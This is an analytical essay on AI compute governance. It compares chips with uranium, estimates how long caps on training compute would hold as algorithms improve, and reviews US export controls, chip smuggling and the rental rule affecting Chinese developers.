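An advanced chip starts as a disc of silicon, which is even more common than uranium. As with uranium, the ability to process it is scarcer than the material. A lithography machine uses light to print the circuit onto the silicon, layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, which the machine makes by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

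Chipmakers use them in factories that cost billions more. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which perform calculations, according to *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. An AI chip also needs very fast memory, which only three companies make in quantity: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

Chip design is less concentrated than Nvidia's market share suggests. IAPS puts that share at 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market, but the figure leaves out Google's chips, which Google mostly rents out or uses itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's own designs provided the equivalent of almost 4 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025. That is about a fifth of the world's AI computing power, so Nvidia's share of the total must be below 80 percent. But TSMC makes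 both companies' chips, so a government that wanted to restrict supply would have fewer firms to deal with in fabrication than in design.

The finished chips go into data centers, few of which are very large. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that about 140 data centers worldwide had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.

### Owning chips and using them

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents. H100-equivalents are based on a chip's highest rated speed, which can differ from its real performance, as was true of the MTOPS ratings of the 1990s.

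Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, less than any of the biggest American owners. That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. IAPS cites 15 percent for China, but that figure comes from an Epoch estimate of supercomputers rather than all chips sold.

Ownership gives a poor picture of who is training models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on, and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) published estimates of what each leading developer was using at the end of 2025:

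| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together, the five leading developers were using about 6 million H100-equivalents, less than half of the total. By then manufacturers had sold about 20 million, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest is used to recommend posts and advertisements, serve other cloud customers, or run models for biology and robotics. Even OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research and training, and the rest to answer users.

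Plutonium is also sometimes held by someone other than its owner. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes but keeps only 8.6 at home, with the rest in Britain and France. Whoever holds the material can refuse to hand it over, just as the owner of a data center can disconnect a tenant. A government that wants to stop a training run can go to the data center's owner, but it has to ask the tenant or inspect the work itself to learn what the run is for.

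The division between owners and users can also change quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data center, Colossus 1, from its competitor xAI. The chips' owner stayed the same, but a different developer began using them. Epoch expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing faster than the industry. If the world's stock of compute tripled every year while theirs quadrupled, a combined share of 20 percent would double in about two and a half years. A few companies would then rent and use most of the world's AI data centers, so regulators would have fewer companies to watch.

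### The two inputs compared

| | Fissile material | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Ore is common; enrichment and reprocessing are difficult | Silicon is common; advanced fabrication is difficult |
| Detectability | Radioactive, but a centrifuge plant can be small | Chips have no radioactive signature, but a large cluster uses tens of megawatts |
| Civilian demand | Large for low-enriched fuel, small for weapon-grade material | Most of the demand, and growing fast |
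| Number of holders | Nine nuclear-armed states have most of it | Five companies own 71 percent; a great many others own or rent the rest |
| Reuse | An explosion uses it up | A chip can do one job after another |
| Depreciation | Plutonium-239 takes 24,000 years to lose half its atoms | Newer chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years |
| How output depends on quantity | No bomb below a minimum amount, then more bombs | More chips allow larger or faster runs, with no minimum |

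For an inspector, the most important difference is that chips can be reused. Uranium in a bomb is missing from somewhere else, so careful accounting can reveal the loss. A chip that has helped to train a forbidden model is still in its rack and looks the same as before. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a chip resembles a centrifuge more than it resembles uranium, because it is a processing tool rather than a raw material. Inspectors can count centrifuges to work out how much uranium a plant could enrich, but they still have to check what it did enrich.

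The last row of the table is a version of Horowitz and Kahn's point that AI has no single moment of acquisition. By the IAEA's measure, a state with half a significant quantity of plutonium has too little for a bomb, but a developer with half as many chips can still do the same training run in twice the time.

Chip depreciation makes compute easier to control only while some countries keep upgrading their chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, so a country that loses access to new ones soon falls behind. But an old chip still performs as many operations as it did when it was new. If every country stopped buying new chips, existing ones would stay competitive, and a hidden stock would keep its value until the hardware wore out.

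### The case for controlling chips like uranium

Sastry and colleagues set out the analogy in an appendix to their paper on compute. Just as mining and enrichment turn ore into a material that can fuel a power station or a bomb, fabrication and training turn silicon into a model with safe and harmful uses. Both processes are expensive and slow, and officials can measure what goes into them. Algorithms and data lack these advantages, because anyone who has a copy can pass it on.

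They also think chips are easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making AI chips have only one manufacturer, whereas each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59. This comparison is fair for equipment but less convincing for the whole barrier. Kemp's study suggests that a country can make a basic centrifuge from goods that are not on any control list, and nobody has found a comparable way to make an advanced AI chip. On current evidence, then, producing leading AI chips alone is harder for a country than enriching uranium alone.

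Belfield, one of the paper's co-authors, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty bars members from exporting nuclear material to states that do not accept inspection. Under the chip agreement, members would likewise refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to any country that an international AI agency had not certified. Each chip would have its own identification number, and sellers would report every transfer to a registry. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start the registry. Random audits would follow, and chips might eventually check their own location.

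The registry would cover only advanced AI chips, which Belfield and colleagues estimate are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Chips in phones, cars and ordinary computers would be exempt. Manufacturers can also build controls into a chip, which is impossible with uranium. A chip could estimate its position from how long signals take to reach it from known places, or stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence.

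The nuclear precedent supports this kind of agreement only as a way to stop AI from spreading to new countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, and they went on making more. Robichaud notes that the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 when the Cold War ended. Suppliers used their control of fissile material to restrain other countries far more than themselves. Using control of compute to stop American companies from training stronger models would mean restraining a supplier, which nuclear exporters rarely attempted.

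### One training run and one bomb

A calculation shows how much of the world's stock a forbidden project would need. An H100 that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which California's law applies. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so finishing in that time would take

2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 32,000 chips.

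The training run uses 0.16 percent of a world stock of 20 million. One significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms, which is 0.002 percent of a stock of 1,240 tonnes. The training run's share is about 80 times as large.

The comparison depends on the compute threshold governments choose. A training run at MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 320 chips for 90 days, or 0.0016 percent of the chip stock, which is slightly less than the bomb's share of the uranium. The stock of chips is also growing, while the stock of uranium hardly changes from year to year. The chip stock tripled in 2025, and if it triples again in 2026, as Epoch expects, the larger run's share will fall to about 0.05 percent.

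Inspectors check particular buildings, and most highly enriched uranium is in military programmes that they never enter. Whether they detect missing uranium depends on how much the site holds and how accurately they can measure it. Comparing shares of the world's stock therefore does not show that a large training run is 80 times harder to hide than a bomb's worth of uranium.

By that standard, a large developer could easily hide a training run. The 32,000 chips would be less than 3 percent of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 and less than 2 percent of what OpenAI was using. The range of Epoch's estimate for OpenAI spans more than 900,000 chips, almost thirty times as many as the run would need. Outside estimates based on power use and company accounts are therefore too imprecise to show that a developer left the run out of its declared work.

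Inspectors inside the data center could count the chips exactly, which is an advantage over measuring plutonium in solution. But the count would be the same whether or not the company had broken the rules, so they would also have to compare the hours the chips were available with the hours of permitted work. A 3 percent error in those accounts would be enough to hide the run, much as a 1 percent error hides ten bombs' worth of plutonium in a large reprocessing plant. The company could also spread the run out by using a tenth of the chips for ten times as long, like a plant operator who removes plutonium a little at a time.

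Hiding the run somewhere new would be more difficult. OpenAI's data centers use about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so 32,000 H100-equivalents would need at least 35 megawatts, as much as 28,000 average American homes. Kemp's centrifuge plant needs only a diesel generator for power. A secret data center is easier to find than a secret enrichment plant, although its power supply looks like that of a legal data center. Getting the chips might not be the hardest part, since Epoch cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 100,000 to China in 2024.

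Inspectors who came every month would have several chances to notice a 90-day run. The same run would take nine days on 320,000 chips if they worked together equally well, and inspectors could not rely on monthly visits to catch it. Nine days is about as long as the IAEA allows for turning uranium metal into bomb parts.

### What the critics get right

Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers, describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. They believe uranium and plutonium meet this condition but chips do not.

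Kemp's findings undermine the first half of this contrast. If most states can enrich uranium without outside help, the nuclear cartel has not met the condition since about the 1980s, yet few new countries have acquired the bomb. The record suggests that this is partly because an imperfect cartel can still limit proliferation and partly because of other factors. Horowitz and Kahn are therefore too quick to rule out chips for being an imperfect barrier.

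Their other, stronger objection is that if open-weight models are good enough for most business, crime and military work, states will have less need for large stocks of controlled chips, and whoever controls the chips will have less influence. Controls on highly enriched uranium don't have this weakness, because nobody can download a substitute for it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly stresses that developers increasingly improve AI without using more computing power.

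Because chips have so many uses, strict controls on them could also expose a great deal of private activity to the authorities and give them a lot of power over it. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and an inspector can check the fuel at a power station without monitoring the people who use the electricity. Chips, however, supply computing directly to the people who use it, and a banned training run may share a building with computers that store hospital records or edit films.

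How serious the critics' objection is depends on the scope of the rule. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing, and a limit that covers only clusters of tens of thousands of chips would affect a few dozen companies. MIRI's limit, which requires registration above 16 H100s, would affect universities, hospitals and many ordinary businesses. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to a treaty that tries to block smaller runs than to one aimed at the largest.

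Klyman and Piliero reject most of the nuclear analogy, but they agree that AI and nuclear technology both depend on finite physical inputs and that governments could use chips to limit who builds the most advanced models. So even some critics of the analogy agree that compute is the part of AI that governments can most easily control.

### Would oil or steel be a better comparison?

IAPS compares compute with oil and with the capacity to make steel. All three are scarce, concentrated in a few countries, and valuable to both armies and businesses. Unlike fissile material, they are useful in proportion to their quantity. A small amount of oil does not make a country a great power, and an oil embargo can weaken an enemy even if some shipments get through.

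The essay points out that the Allies' control of oil gave them a major advantage in the Second World War, and that production of advanced AI chips is even more concentrated. But its example of the American embargo on Japan in 1941 also shows that cutting off a resource can lead to war instead of restraint. The embargo deprived Japan of its main source of oil, and within months Japan went to war to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

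Oil differs from chips because people burn it. An oil embargo weakens a country as its reserves run out, whereas a country cut off from new chips keeps the computing power it already has. Steel mills are more like chips, since they keep producing for years, and governments have tried to cap their output. In 1946 the Allies limited steel production in occupied Germany to 5.8 million tons a year, far below the pre-war level. They could enforce the limit because they had troops in the country and steel mills are impossible to hide. In 1947 Britain and the United States raised the limit to 10.7 million tons for their own zones, because Western Europe needed German steel to rebuild. By the early 1950s the Allies had given up the limit because they wanted the steel, though they could still have enforced it.

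## How long would a hold on compute last

Physics roughly fixes how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needs. Designers learned to use less than the first bombs did, but they can't keep halving the amount. AI developers have been able to keep halving the compute needed for a given ability, because they keep finding better algorithms and training data. This is called a gain in algorithmic efficiency. As a result, a limit on compute that blocks an ability today can allow it later.

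A simple model gives the time this takes. Suppose an ability needs a training run of *C*₀ FLOP today, and each year developers can reach it with *g* times less. After *t* years it needs

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ.

The time until the requirement falls to some lower level *C*₁ is therefore

*t* = ln(*C*₀/*C*₁) / ln(*g*).

An ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, would come within a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level in MIRI's draft treaty, once efficiency had improved a hundredfold. That would take about 4.2 years if efficiency improves threefold a year (ln 100 ÷ ln 3), or two years if it improves tenfold a year.

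Making the cap ten times stricter would extend the hold by only about two years if efficiency improves threefold a year, and by one year if it improves tenfold.

### How fast does the requirement fall?

The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied hundreds of language models in 2024. They found that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, with a yearly gain of about 2.8-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible.

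The researchers began with small models, taking out one modern technique at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most techniques saved less than a factor of two. When the researchers tested the techniques together, the saving was 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold suggested by multiplying the individual savings and far less than 22,000-fold.

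They then trained models of several sizes and found that one invention, the transformer, mattered more as models grew. The transformer is the design behind today's chatbots, and from 2017 it replaced an older design called the LSTM. It needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of prediction, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the trend gives a saving of about 350-fold. A later correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on reduces the compute needed at that scale by a further 3.7-fold.

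On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the gains the researchers could reconstruct. Those gains total 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, the hundredfold fall takes 6.2 years instead of 4.2.

The lower figure rests on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, less than a three-thousandth as many as the 100-billion-weight model in the earlier example. The study also stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change alone was equivalent to a tenfold increase in the compute for the first stage of training. A steady tenfold gain would need an advance of that size every year, which is well above the historical rate, though AI systems that do AI research might make it possible.

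For a regulator, even 2.1 could be too high in most years, because part of that growth comes from comparing ever larger models with an obsolete design, the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues show that a developer who scaled up one modern design every year would appear to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency when measured against the LSTM, but nothing when measured against a standard transformer. The compute needed for a fixed ability falls only when someone invents a better method, and large inventions have been rare. The requirement may therefore stay level for several years and then drop suddenly. A cap designed around a smooth threefold decline would be stricter than necessary for a while and then much too loose.

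### Falling prices measure something else

People who claim that compute limits will fail quickly often cite much larger numbers. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. If we used 13 for *g*, the hundredfold fall would take only 1.8 years.

But that figure is the price users pay for an answer, which depends on chip prices, competition and model size as well as algorithms. A developer can train a large model at great expense and then distill it into a small one that is cheap to run. The price to users then falls sharply, even though someone still had to pay for the large training run.

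Price estimates also vary too widely to give a single rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which prices at a fixed level of performance fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, and another in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on a second.

An existing ability is harder to keep from the public when models are cheap to run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail frontier models by a year or less.

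### What changes if the leaders are capped too?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given ability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the largest, can get a better model from the same compute. The biggest investor therefore discovers a new ability first, and is well ahead again by the time a smaller one reaches it.

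Suppose three developers are limited to training runs of 10²⁶, 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ FLOP, and a dangerous ability initially requires 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that requirement falls threefold a year, the largest developer reaches the ability after one year, the second after about three and the smallest after about five. Governments would have roughly four years from when the ability first appears until the smallest developer reaches it. They could use this time to prepare defences, perhaps with the leader's more advanced models.

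A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that applied to everyone would change both dates. Nobody would have the ability until the fifth year, but all three developers could then reach it at about the same time, so the four years of warning would disappear. In practice, the leader's better staff and data would preserve some of the gap. Many others could also reach it, because at $2 an hour for an H100, the chip time for a 10²⁴ FLOP run costs about $1.4 million, which plenty of universities and companies could afford.

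A long freeze also makes cheating more rewarding. If training efficiency tripled every year for four years, a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model that would take about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP today, while everyone else would still be limited to runs a hundred times smaller. This was less of a problem for the naval treaties, since an illegal battleship was perhaps twice the permitted size.

### Would a cap slow its own decay?

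Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute might substantially slow algorithmic progress. If the most valuable inventions deliver their full benefit only in large models, researchers confined to small ones may overlook them. For example, developers had to correct their rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of text it trains on. The earlier rule worked well in the range where its inventors had tested it, and the harm from its error became apparent only above that range.

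But the level of the cap matters a great deal. The study's calculation used a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is more than 70 times higher, so it would have allowed all the gains the study describes. The transformer's advantage was already visible in tiny models. The cap would hide only inventions whose advantages can't be shown without larger runs, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

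Scarcity may also push researchers to use chips more efficiently. Graylin, an analyst quoted by the German broadcaster DW, says American chip restrictions forced Chinese laboratories to be "more creative and efficient". A shortage could give researchers a stronger motive to find efficiency gains but fewer chances to experiment. Restricting the research itself, as MIRI proposes, would probably slow those gains more reliably than a cap on compute.

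### Four years of American chip controls

The United States has been trying to limit China's AI compute since October 2022, so there is some evidence about how such a hold works in practice. The restrictions have tightened overall, though *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says this happened "in fits and starts". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the successor to the office that limited computer exports in the 1990s, is responsible for the restrictions.

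Nvidia responded to the early export rules by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 there until the US government banned them in October 2023, and then the H20 until April 2025. Sales to Chinese companies abroad have also required a licence since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, and the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters in May 2026 that this requirement was still in force. In January 2026 the government loosened the controls. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that officials would now consider applications to sell chips such as the H200 to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default.

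| Date | American rule | What Chinese developers could still do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted the most advanced AI chips | Buy the A800 and H800 |
| October–November 2023 | Banned those two; required licences for Chinese companies abroad | Buy the H20, or rent chips from foreign owners |
| April 2025 | Banned the H20 | Rent abroad, use Chinese chips, or buy from smugglers |
| January 2026 | Allowed case-by-case licences for the H200 | Buy some H200s legally as well |
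| November 2026 | Required licences for large-scale rental abroad | Rent smaller amounts, apply for licences, use Chinese chips, or buy from smugglers |

The broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses for chip exports worldwide and controlled some model weights, but it never took effect. The Trump administration declined to enforce it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

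### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

Other evidence points to smuggling on a similar scale, though none of it gives an exact count. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares customs records for those years. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. Countries' trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is very large. *No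 Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. At the 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent that OpenAI's data centers use, that would be around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch's range.

Smuggling is often hard to tell from legal rental. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Chinese customers. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of these chips when it audited the company in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of the compute available to China. Only about 40,000 H200s entered mainland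 China legally in the first eleven months after Washington allowed the sales.

By Epoch's middle estimate, smugglers delivered enough chips for 20 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, each lasting 90 days.

### Chips made in China

Chinese production is a slower way around the controls. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts 2026 production at about 1.5 million AI chips for Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, and about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best chip of 2026 is half as fast as Nvidia's H100 and a seventh as fast as its B300. With fewer and slower chips, Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia.

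Huawei's main obstacle is lithography. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the machines that print the densest circuits, and Somala and Bye don't expect Chinese-made ones until after 2030. Huawei plans to compensate with larger chips, stacked circuits and systems that link 8,192 chips. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, in the performance of each chip and in total output.

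A country can be four years behind and still have enough compute to be dangerous. Huawei's chips for 2026, at half an H100 each, would amount to as many as 750,000 H100-equivalents, which is probably more than smugglers had delivered in all previous years. If the chips worked together as efficiently as Nvidia's, 5 percent of them could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in three months.

The four-year gap also depends on Nvidia continuing to increase production. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the United States and its allies froze production while China kept expanding, Huawei would match Nvidia's current output of compute by about 2030. Export controls alone could therefore protect an American pause for only a few years.

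### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could legally rent restricted chips abroad if the owner was not Chinese. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports the American government's claim that Moonshot, a Beijing developer, had bought advanced Nvidia systems and also rented time on foreign ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data center that supplies a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get one. The bureau considers smuggling especially likely from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so exports to those countries also need licences, unless they go to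 American companies that meet reporting requirements.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A customer renting that many would need about ten years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but only 38 days for one of 10²⁴. The rule therefore obstructs work at the frontier but would not help enforce a cap as low as MIRI's.

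It also exempts systems that recommend products and posts, a large commercial use of AI chips. A data center owner will have to know whether a Chinese customer is ranking videos or training a model, which is the same problem of telling one use from another.

Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia in the week of the announcement, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this to become a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot was already short of chips and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its Kimi K3 model in July, according to Shen's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU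 crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (2026).

Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, has fallen behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion weights. One of the newspaper's sources blamed this partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a model a quarter of that size, which it says performs as well as models of 2 to 3 trillion weights. If so, better design has already made up for some of the lost compute.

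### Delay and denial

The decay formula gives a rough prediction of how far behind China should be. A developer with 1/25 of its rival's compute would reach the same ability ln(25)/ln(*g*) years later. That lag is about three years if *g* is threefold a year, 1.4 years if it is tenfold, and 4.3 years if it is 2.1-fold.

The actual gap has been much smaller. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by about four months in 2026. *Where Are They Now* cites a Stanford estimate that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from over 30 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7 percent in March 2026. The controls were in force throughout that period.

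Smuggling and renting explain part of the difference, because Chinese developers never had to rely on Huawei alone. They could also concentrate their chips on a few models, read published research, and distill stronger foreign models. The controls may still have held them back. Chinese companies might have caught up or pulled ahead without them, though nobody can observe what would have happened.

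Four years of controls have therefore delayed Chinese developers but have not kept them from any level of ability for long. The delay may now increase, because Washington is restricting rental and American companies are making distillation harder. The best evidence for this is only a forecast from Moonshot, given anonymously within days of the rule. Even if the forecast is right, Moonshot would still release stronger models, at half its previous pace.

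This is useful evidence about a hold over rivals who want to escape it and can buy from suppliers willing to break the law. China would have less reason to evade a limit it had accepted and that also applied to the United States. But the smuggling estimates suggest that compliance could be hard to verify. American officials have tried to stop the trade for years, and estimates of its size still differ by more than a factor of five.

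### Compute that a limit on training runs misses

Most proposals base their limit on the number of operations in a single training run. But a developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer when someone uses it. This moves some of the computing from training to inference, which a limit on training does not cover. The estimate that reasoning models were worth a tenfold increase in training compute suggests how large this gap is, though Gundlach and colleagues note that these models cost users substantially more to run. A limit on the total number of chips would still restrict long reasoning on a large scale.

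The loss should be counted only once. If regulators set a cap after measuring models that already reason at length, the cap accounts for existing techniques, and only new ones will weaken it.

Developers can also spread a training run over several data centers that exchange their results. This makes the work slower and harder to coordinate, but each site looks smaller in satellite images and to a visiting inspector. A limit on total operations would still cover such a run, but a limit on cluster size would not. The November rule therefore adds together data centers that share work over a network.

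### Years gained and lost

The table converts these factors into years, using efficiency gains of 2.1-fold to tenfold a year. The first five rows cover a worldwide cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, and the last three cover denying chips to one country.

| Factor | Effect | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold margin below the ability | Gives 2 to 6 years | The cap stays at 10²⁴ |
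| Lowering the cap as efficiency improves | Adds 2 to 6 years | Regulators can go as low as 10²² |
| Slower efficiency research under the cap | Adds 0 to 6 years | Between no effect and half the usual pace |
| New ways of reasoning at inference time | Remove 0 to 3 years | An advance worth up to tenfold |
| Training spread over several sites | Removes 0 to 3 years | Nothing if inspectors find every site; otherwise up to ten sites, each at the cap |
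| Reliance on Chinese chips | Gives 1.4 to 4.3 years | 25 times less compute than the leader |
| Smuggled chips | Remove 1 month to 1 year | Epoch's range, added to China's other compute |
| Loss of rented chips | Adds 6 months or more per release | Moonshot's forecast |

These figures overlap, so adding up a column would be misleading. At the historical rates of 2.1-fold to threefold, a fixed cap would hold for about four to six years. One new advance on the scale of reasoning models would cut that to two or three years.

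Regulators could roughly double the time by lowering the cap every year, but they could not keep lowering it indefinitely. One H100 can complete a run of 10²² FLOP in less than ten months, for about $14,000. To enforce a limit at that level, a government would have to watch individual chips. It would also have to find the older ones that companies had sold, including any that smugglers moved while the controls covered only large clusters.
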